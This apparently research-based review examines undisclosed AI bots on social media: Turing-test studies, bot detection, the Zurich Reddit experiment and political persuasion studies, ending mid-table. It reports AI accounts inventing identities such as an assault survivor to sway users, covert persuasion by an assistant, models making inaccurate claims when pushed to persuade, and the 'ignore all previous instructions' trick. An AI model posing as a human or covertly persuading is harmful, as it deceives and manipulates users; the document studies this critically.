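Most experiments on this question derive from a game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden woman and a hidden man who pretends to be her. Turing suggested replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. In the version that researchers now call the Turing test, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

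A bot can pass as human more easily in a social media feed than in a Turing test, where the interrogator knows that one of the two respondents is a machine and can keep asking questions. Someone who comes across Carol, the invented resident of Millbrook, sees about 40 words about the number 12 bus, is not looking for bots, and will probably scroll on without asking her anything. The Clemson network's bots never answered replies, so an interrogator could have become suspicious after a second message, but few X users had a reason to send one. In the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, users never suggested in their discussions that the accounts might be AI.

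A feed offers some evidence that the game lacks, such as an account's profile and earlier posts. But checking these takes time, and few people would do it for a comment about a bus lane.

### What counts as passing

If an interrogator has to pick the human from one person and one machine, guessing gives the right answer half the time. So if interrogators pick the machine in 50 percent of games, they cannot tell it from a person. A machine that fools 30 percent of interrogators does much worse, since the other 70 percent identify it.

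The 30 percent figure is nevertheless a popular pass mark. It comes from Turing's separate prediction that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* points out that Turing never made this his criterion for passing.

In other experiments, the judge talks with one partner at a time. The 50 percent mark means less there, because a judge who calls everyone human gives the machine a perfect score. Researchers therefore have to compare the machine's score with that of real people. In one such test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time after a five-minute conversation, compared with 67 percent for real people. If a judge met equal numbers of each, about 56 percent of the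 verdicts would be correct, a little better than guessing.

### Live conversations

The same researchers then used the stricter two-way choice in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. They played 1,023 games, in which an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human.

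Some of the language models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, the rule-based program from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention. The researchers later repeated the test with 205 new participants and games of 15 minutes:

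| AI system | Chosen as the human, 5-minute games | Chosen as the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

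The persona made a very large difference. People who run undisclosed bots normally write a persona for them, so the higher figures are more relevant to politics.

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, although a perfect imitation of a person would score 50. They must have noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each conversation with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and a shy teenager who uses slang may fit their idea of a person better than many people do. Some interrogators even chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

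Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games and asked about things like opinions and feelings in half. Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Small talk is a weak test because a model's training text contains many descriptions of ordinary life. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions, the trick that exposed some bots on X. It is unclear whether these methods improved accuracy or better interrogators happened to use them. Knowing about language models or often using chatbots gave no consistent advantage.

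The longer games produced nearly three times as many messages, but interrogators still could not identify the systems with personas. GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4.5, so a newer model is not necessarily better at posing as a person, although the difference in game length makes the comparison uncertain.

A smaller test suggests that the result is not confined to English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, a language and culture that the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. People do better with speech, classifying 73 percent of spoken dialogues correctly in *Human or Machine?* (2026), but most social bots only need to write.

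### Reading a discussion

Many people on social media read arguments without joining them. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers can recognise a discussion in which a language model wrote every comment. They had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B write a replacement for each comment in real Reddit discussions, keeping the usernames, the order of replies and the approximate length of each comment. They then showed 203 participants the real and generated versions side by side and asked which was human.

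Participants mistook the generated discussion for the human one in 39 percent of 1,205 comparisons. Bouleimen and colleagues note that this exceeds the traditional 30 percent threshold. But participants would have been wrong 50 percent of the time by guessing, so they could evidently see some difference. They mistook 44 percent of Llama's discussions for human ones, compared with 34 percent of GPT-4o's.

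Several features of the experiment made the task easier than it would be in a feed. Participants knew that one discussion was artificial and could compare it with a real one, and the models had no personas. The participants who did best most often mentioned style, such as comments that were too formal or had too little slang. An operator could fix some of these flaws with better instructions. But the discussions covered subjects such as food, health and sport, and an angry political argument may be harder for a model to imitate.

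Participants were most accurate when discussions had eight comments. With 16 comments, their accuracy fell close to chance, perhaps because they lost concentration.

An earlier experiment did involve politics. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) created bots from ten personas and three models of the time, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The bots discussed world events with 36 people on a private server running Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host. According to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, the experiment had three rounds of four days, and participants tried to identify the bots after each round. They knew bots were present, but only 42 percent of their judgements were correct.

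In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues then showed threads from this experiment to 1,095 people who had not taken part. These readers had to mark which of the first five replies came from bots, and were also right 42 percent of the time.

Participants may have scored below 50 percent, the rate expected from tossing a coin, because they did not know how many bots there were. If most of the accounts were bots, someone who assumed that most were people would score below 50 percent. The people in the original experiment had also received personas to play, written in the same way as the bots' instructions, which probably made them sound more like bots than ordinary users do. The result is therefore better evidence that people found the task hard than of how often they would fail on a real platform.

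The persona affected the participants' judgements much more than the model did. Two of the personas they were least likely to detect were organised, strategically minded women who shared political opinions.

### What software notices

Software can find clear differences between human and AI text even where readers struggle. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine freely available models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics, each in the style of a particular user. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on equal numbers of labelled human and AI replies, then tested it on replies not used in training.

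When the researchers gave the models a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model and platform. They then tried to make the replies more human, for example by giving the models samples of the user's writing, but the classifier was still right about 70 to 80 percent of the time after the most effective adjustments.

Emotional tone, including hostility, was the most persistent difference between model-written and human replies. This may partly result from training models to be helpful and polite, since models with such training were easier to detect than versions without it. A larger model was no harder to detect than smaller ones. The replies hardest to detect also tended to be further in meaning from what the real user had written. That is a problem for researchers who want to simulate a particular person, but less so for a bot operator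 who only needs a plausible reply.

Whole networks of generated bots can differ from real users too. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) used software to generate 45,745 accounts that argued about a fictitious song contest, with GPT-4.1-mini writing the posts. They compared these accounts with data on about 200 million real X users. The generated posts had nearly twice as many first-person pronouns as people's posts and four times as many hashtags. They contained no swear words and almost no positive or negative language.

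The connections among the generated accounts formed star shapes with separate clusters, while those around a typical person were more intertwined. The star pattern came largely from a simulation rule that made accounts interact mainly with others in the same community or with the same message. Some language differences were also easy to reduce. Adding an abusive example to the instructions raised the rate of abusive words to about the human level, although the posts remained much less emotional overall.

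*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) shows that software can often identify the human in conversations that often fool people. The researchers gave software 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and had it pick the human in each pair. The original interrogators had been right about 55 percent of the time. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 percent of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, was right 89 percent of the time.

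GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are to a language model. After "I waited forty minutes for the", the word "bus" is very likely and "wretched" is much less so. Text from a language model tends to contain more of the likely words than text written by a person. A single word reveals almost nothing, but a program can add up these small differences over a whole conversation. Readers do not calculate these probabilities.

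This also explains why giving the AI a persona reduced human interrogators' accuracy from 69 to 40 percent and Claude's from 96 to 59 percent, but hardly changed GPTZero's. Slang and a shy manner change the reader's impression, but apparently not the text's statistical pattern.

Software can also become more accurate by comparing an account's posts with one another. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) found that each language-model bot's posts tended to resemble one another, a pattern that can't be seen in a single post. Having more posts also helps when a program classifies each one separately. If the program were right about each post 75 percent of the time and its errors were independent, the majority verdict on 11 posts would be right about 97 percent of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because a program that misclassifies one of an account's posts is likely to misclassify others.

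Software does not recognise every bot reliably. Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled replies from the models it had to detect, an advantage that a platform may not have. GPTZero was right only 59 percent of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which does not write like a language model. Yang and Menczer found that the text detectors available in 2023 could not reliably distinguish the fox8 botnet's accounts from people.

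### When people call each other bots

In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges mistook a third of the human participants for machines. Such errors affect many users when bots are rare. In a thread with 95 people and five bots, a reader who judged 80 percent of each group correctly would identify four bots and mistake 19 people for bots.

Social media users often accuse each other of being bots. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, searched English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 and used a language model to identify more than nine million that made this accusation. The accusations became much more frequent around 2017, and people increasingly used "bot" as an insult that denied the other person's humanity. The authors conclude that researchers should not use such accusations uncritically to train or test bot detectors. For the same reason, the number of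 users who say they have met bots is a poor guide to how many bots there are.

Evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to take an account for a bot when they disagree with it. Assenmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wischnewski and colleagues showed participants openly partisan accounts, some of them bots. Participants as a whole were no more likely to see opponents as bots, but more experienced Twitter users were more likely to do so, possibly because they used "bot" to express disagreement. Halperin examined 525 comments that mentioned bots on Israeli politicians' Facebook pages before the 2019 elections, and found that partisan commenters used the word to belittle real right-wing users.

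Calling someone a bot lets people dismiss an argument without answering it. Suppose a real Millbrook resident writes that her mother has a disabled permit and nobody can tell them where she will be able to park. If someone replies "nice try, bot", the discussion may turn to whether the resident exists, leaving her question about parking unanswered. She will also struggle to prove that she is a person, because a language model could also write an indignant reply or add details about her mother.

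People who write formally may be especially likely to attract suspicion, since readers associate that style with AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found online reviewers who called books AI-generated even though they could not contain text from a language model. The reviewers apparently objected to writing they found generic or repetitive. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites research showing that suspicion of automation can reduce trust between people whether or not anyone has used AI.

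Moderators face the same uncertainty when they decide who can join a community. In a passage quoted in *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, Kyle Kingsbury describes language-model spam accounts applying to join Mastodon servers. Kingsbury writes that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community", and sees no reliable way to exclude these accounts without also rejecting real people.

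## Do conversations with bots change political views?

In experiments, conversations with language models have changed people's political views by from two or three points to more than ten on a 100-point scale, though most of the change wears off within months. Nearly all of these experiments used paid volunteers. In the best-known exception, researchers from the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on Reddit who did not know they were in a study.

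### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team ran undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider or modify their opinion, the poster awards the commenter a "delta". The team measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta.

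The team's summary of the experiment, *Can AI Change Your View?*, sets out how the accounts produced a reply:

1. A language model with web search screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which some of the models lacked.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them for topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the personalised condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
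4. Language models drafted 16 replies.
5. Another model judged the drafts in a knockout tournament.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

A researcher also reviewed every comment for harmful content, which made these hybrid accounts.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. More than half of these posts later disappeared from the forum, and the team analysed the remaining 478:

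| Source of the reply | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post and the poster's inferred traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | The post, plus extra training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

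Personalisation made little difference, since the first two intervals overlap almost completely. Training a model on successful comments from the forum seems to have made it less persuasive.

### How much the deltas prove

The random assignment covered only the three kinds of AI reply, so the comparison with people is weaker. Ordinary users chose which posts to answer, and some of their comments were probably careless, whereas the AI accounts posted the best of 16 drafts. The team partly addressed this by examining individual users who had written at least 30 comments in a year. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than about 99 percent of these users.

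The missing posts could also have inflated the bots' success rates, if people whom the bots failed to persuade were more likely to delete their posts. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Assuming three groups of similar size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6 percent, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 percent, but this apparently includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts.

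The forum makes persuasion easier because people who post there ask others to contradict them. A delta can also mark a small concession. In one discussion that the team reproduced, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gave a delta for "factors that I previously ignored", but may still have favoured the proposal. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought, and deltas are little evidence of how a discussion affected the many people who read it without commenting.

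The team decided not to publish the study, so other researchers have only the short summary to judge it by. It is unclear, for example, whether the human baseline also left out deleted posts. The experiment is still good evidence that an undisclosed bot can win arguments on a forum where people ask for them. It may be much harder to persuade a reader in an angry thread on X who hasn't asked for an argument.

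### Deceiving the users

The Zurich accounts often invented experiences to support their arguments. According to The Decoder, one posed as a male survivor of sexual assault in a discussion of sexual violence. Another claimed to have been a surrogate mother and argued against a ban on paid surrogacy. Others pretended to be doctors, lawyers or veterans. The team falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

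The forum prohibits undisclosed AI accounts, and the researchers contacted its moderators only after they had collected their data. The moderators then told the users, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. In a defence quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers apologised for breaking the rules, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university's ethics commission gave the project's leader a formal warning, but judged the risks to users to be minimal and did not think they justified suppressing the results.

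The researchers' strongest defence for keeping the experiment secret is that people may respond differently if they know they are arguing with an AI. But the accounts could have hidden that they were AI without posing as survivors of sexual assault, and the team could have asked the moderators in advance, as other researchers had done. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method deceives nobody, although it cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

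Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum's members may no longer trust that they are arguing with people. That loss of trust would harm the forum even if the bots changed no one's mind.

### Experiments with willing participants

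Researchers who ask for consent can measure opinions before and after a conversation and compare the change with that in a control group. An influential early example is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024), in which a language model argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed, using evidence tailored to that belief. The conversations reduced these beliefs substantially, and the reduction lasted. Many people had assumed that such beliefs were essentially impervious to evidence, as Boissin, Costello and colleagues recount in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025).

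*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, is the largest study of political persuasion. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The study covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

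In the average condition, agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Everyone could have moved about nine points, or a minority could have moved much further, so the figure is not the percentage of participants who changed sides.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made a model more persuasive:

- **Facts and evidence.** Models instructed to supply information shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well.
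- **Selecting replies.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 drafts would be most persuasive. Choosing drafts this way added 2.3 points for freely available models.
- **Size.** Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- **Personalisation.** Information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, which fits the small difference on Reddit.

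The second finding matters most for covert operations, because an operator can run a small model without AI companies seeing how it is used. Draft selection raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Greater persuasion tended to come with lower accuracy. By the researchers' measure, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate overall. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, but that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

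The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The false claims may appear because a model pressed to produce more and more claims runs short of true ones.

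### Voters and presidential candidates

People may be easier to persuade about an unfamiliar policy than about a candidate they already know well. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). In the main experiment, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

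The conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and the effect was larger among people who initially opposed that candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after roughly six minutes, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections.

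Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect on the ballot measure reached double figures, presumably because fewer voters had firm opinions about it. Factual arguments again worked well. Most of the claims were accurate, but models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had instructed all the models to stick to facts.

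### Conversation compared with a single message

Most people who come across a political bot read one reply and move on. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study tested a similar situation, in which participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. According to the study's final text, a message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. A single message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

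Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The two results may be compatible, because reliably detecting a difference of three points requires a very large sample.

A reply on social media is usually much shorter than 200 words, and length matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including professional fundraisers and 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more.

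The AI systems averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages and delays like the debaters', its advantage over debaters who had received further coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, that number closely correlated with how far opinions moved.

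A bot posing as a local resident faces the same limit. In the bus lane example, Carol's program writes posts of fewer than 40 words and waits twenty minutes before sending each one. If it sent 300 words of statistics within a second, it might make a stronger case, but few readers would believe that Carol worked at a garden centre. The slower AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, but its conversations averaged more than six exchanges. With a twenty-minute wait before each post, Carol would have to keep the resident talking for about two hours to match that.

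### How long the effects last

Some of the effect outlasts the conversation. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report a similar figure, about a third, for Lin and colleagues' experiment on presidential candidates.

Much less of the persuasive effect remains after several months. For the 2026 comparison with debaters and fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the same study, AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. When participants could donate again about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the fundraisers' was detectable.

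An effect of 1.9 points after so long is still notable for one conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. It also suggests that participants had not merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But because the effect decays, a conversation in the week before a vote would matter more than the same conversation months earlier, unless the bot could talk to the same person repeatedly.

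### Why an undisclosed bot may do less

Paying participants removes several obstacles that a bot on social media would face. Participants in these studies read the messages, stayed for at least a few exchanges and usually knew that their partner was an AI. In the experiment on presidential candidates, they also knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) identifies the need for people to opt in as a fundamental difficulty for AI persuasion. It estimates that a campaign could get voters to talk with a chatbot through the research site Prolific for about $2.39 each, including the payment to the participant.

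The most informative test outside a short survey is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose AI assistant and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each participant's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

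The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about ten times as much as the 0.05 points from eight weeks of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues also treated the answers as votes on a monthly payment of $1,500. The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while the estimate for covert persuasion was 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero.

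Part of the explanation is that basic income rarely came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. But the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only about 0.09 points. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

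Participants with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to rate it as biased and as trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might change more minds, but it would also be easier to catch.

The experiment does not settle how effective an undisclosed social bot would be, because such a bot differs from this assistant. It can search for people who are already discussing a subject instead of waiting for the subject to come up, which should make it more effective. But people had chosen to use the assistant and had four weeks to get used to it, whereas a stranger's reply on X competes with every other post in the feed, and other users can contradict it in public. These differences should make the bot less effective.

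There is still little evidence from social media itself. In another experiment on Reddit, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), accounts that appeared to be run by humans or bots gave users symbolic awards, for example for a logical argument. The awards did not make recipients more active, and could reduce activity when they came from bots that explained they had picked the winner by lottery. The study did not measure political views, and its accounts did not argue with anyone. Oda and colleagues caution that users may be less resistant to bots that simulate human conversation.

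The change in views measured after policy conversations in a paid study is probably close to an upper estimate for a typical encounter with an undisclosed bot. The effect on votes also depends on how many people the bot reaches.

### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

Some laws now require AI systems to identify themselves, but in most experiments that measured changes in opinion, such disclosure reduced persuasion little or not at all.

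In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, others saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not ignored it.

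Labels made no significant difference in conversations either. Boissin and colleagues had GPT-4o argue against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs held by 955 people. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Both groups' beliefs weakened by about the same amount. Many participants in the expert group evidently thought they were talking to a person, since 45 percent described the expert in human terms and only 21 percent suspected an AI.

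Earlier research was more mixed. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one study in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. But people's ratings of an argument do not always match its effect on their opinions. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) points to the same distinction, since its title also reports "limited broader effects". In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots worked despite people perceiving them as AI, which suggests that a label can make them somewhat less effective.

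Telling people what a bot is trying to do reduces its influence much more clearly than labelling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that promoted a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

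The label added little because 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Learning about the instructions gave them a reason to be suspicious, and they reported silently arguing back more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that suspicion of bias may work similarly.

These results do not transfer directly to undisclosed bots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their experiment cannot show whether labels help in a social media feed, where people may not know that software wrote a post. The other two label experiments are closer to that situation, because without a label many participants would have taken the writer for a person. But in both, the model relied mainly on evidence, which a reader can assess without knowing who presented it.

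A false personal story is different because its argument depends on the people in it being real. When Carol writes that nobody can tell her disabled mother where to park, an AI label would reveal that neither Carol nor her mother exists. Gallegos and colleagues expected labels to matter more for messages that sound personal and human. The Zurich accounts told many such stories, but the team did not compare them with labelled accounts. A label would also undermine synthetic consensus, since fifty replies against a bus lane mean little if readers can see that software wrote them all.

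Disclosure may also affect whether people agree to talk at all, which the conversation experiments could not measure. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Respondents found contact by an AI chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than contact by a human campaigner, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. An operator who doesn't disclose that the chatbot is a bot avoids these reactions unless people find out.

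## How are bots detected, and can bot counts be trusted?

Outsiders have to infer which accounts are undisclosed bots from what the accounts do in public. Some detection software estimates how bot-like each account is, while other software looks for groups of accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Both approaches find real bots, but neither gives a reliable total for a whole platform or debate. The best-known totals come from scoring single accounts, which can produce as many errors as there are bots.

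### Scoring a single account

Many academic counts of bots rely on Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University first released as BotOrNot. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked at the time. The software downloaded up to 200 of an account's latest tweets and 100 tweets that mentioned it, and calculated 1,150 measurements, or features. Some came from the profile, such as the account's age, the number of digits in its name and whether it still had the default picture. Others described the time between its tweets, the network of accounts it retweeted and mentioned, and the text of its tweets, including their length, mix of nouns and verbs, and emotional tone.

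A random forest, a program made up of many decision trees, then turned these features into a bot score between 0 and 1. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account is less than 60 days old, and then classifies the account as bot or human. The program builds the trees from accounts that people have already labelled as bot or human, choosing tests that separate the two groups well. The score is roughly the share of trees that classify the account as a bot.

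Suppose a Millbrook news feed posts a link every ten minutes, day and night. Most trees would classify it as a bot, and it might score 0.9, while a resident who posts a few times a week about buses might score 0.1. Carol, the invented resident whose replies come from a language model, would probably score closer to the resident than to the news feed, because she has a full profile, posts little at night and varies her posts.

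Varol and colleagues began with about 16,000 human accounts and 15,000 bots that other researchers had caught years earlier with honeypots, accounts set up to attract spammers. On this data the software had an AUC of 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen bot would score higher than a randomly chosen human 95 percent of the time. On a newer set of 3,000 accounts that volunteers had labelled by hand, the AUC fell to 0.85. Training on both sets raised it to 0.94, but the newer bots still tended to score around 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the honeypot bots.

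The volunteers' labels were uncertain, because people are poor at recognising bots. The volunteers spent about 35 seconds on each account, and pairs who saw the same account agreed 75 percent of the time.

Scoring works best when automation is obvious from an account's own activity, as with aggregator accounts, spam bots and amplifier bots that retweet constantly. Botometer could not score accounts that had never tweeted, so it missed bots that only liked posts or followed people. It also mistook some people for bots, especially those who retweeted heavily, tweeted in several languages or posted automatically from other apps. Organisations' accounts caused errors too, because several people and programs often share them.

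### Looking for accounts that act alike

Group methods compare accounts with one another instead of checking whether each one looks human. A program might count how often two accounts like the same posts within the same minute, then link any pair that matches far more often than expected by chance. Investigators can then examine the clusters of linked accounts.

Suppose the *Millbrook Herald* publishes 1,000 stories in a month and two readers each share 20 of them. If they choose independently and every story is equally popular, they will have 0.4 stories in common on average. Two accounts with 18 in common, shared in the same order, very probably have the same operator or the same instructions. Real readers tend to share the same big stories, so a detection program has to allow for popularity, for example by giving more weight to matches on obscure stories.

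Myth Detector, a Georgian fact-checking project, found groups of this kind in 2026. JAMnews' *Myth Detector* describes 230 fake accounts that created an appearance of support for the prime minister's statements. Most of the profiles listed a move to a Georgian city between 20 and 24 July 2026, and they mainly liked posts containing the same few conspiracy claims. A move in that period stands out only because many profiles share it. In October, JAMnews' *Six-fingered ‘trolls’ working for Georgia’s authorities* (2026) reported that Myth Detector had identified 445 Facebook profiles that coordinated likes on officials' posts.

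These signs are evidence of coordination, not automation, since paid staff with a list of posts to like could leave the same traces. Group methods can also flag people who coordinate openly, such as party volunteers pasting the same message. They miss bots that act alone, and a method designed for one kind of coordination may miss another. Cresci and colleagues note that a program designed to find synchronised retweets would probably be useless against bots that follow accounts en masse.

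Single-account scores and group methods therefore tend to find different bots:

| Kind of bot | Scoring one account | Comparing accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator account | Often finds it, from its regular timing and constant links | Misses it if it acts alone |
| Amplifier bot | Often finds it if it reposts constantly, but not if it mainly likes or follows | Often finds it, because many bots promote the same posts |
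| Scripted replier | Often finds it, from repeated text | Finds it if several accounts use the same script |
| Hybrid account | Often misses it | May find it if it belongs to a coordinated group |
| Conversational bot | Often misses it | May find a network through shared links, targets or timing, but misses a lone persona |

### Why an accurate detector can produce a bad count

Suppose a detector is right about 90 percent of bots and 90 percent of humans, and a researcher uses it on 10,000 accounts. The result depends heavily on how many of the accounts are bots:

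| | 10% are bots | 2% are bots | None are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 200 | 0 |
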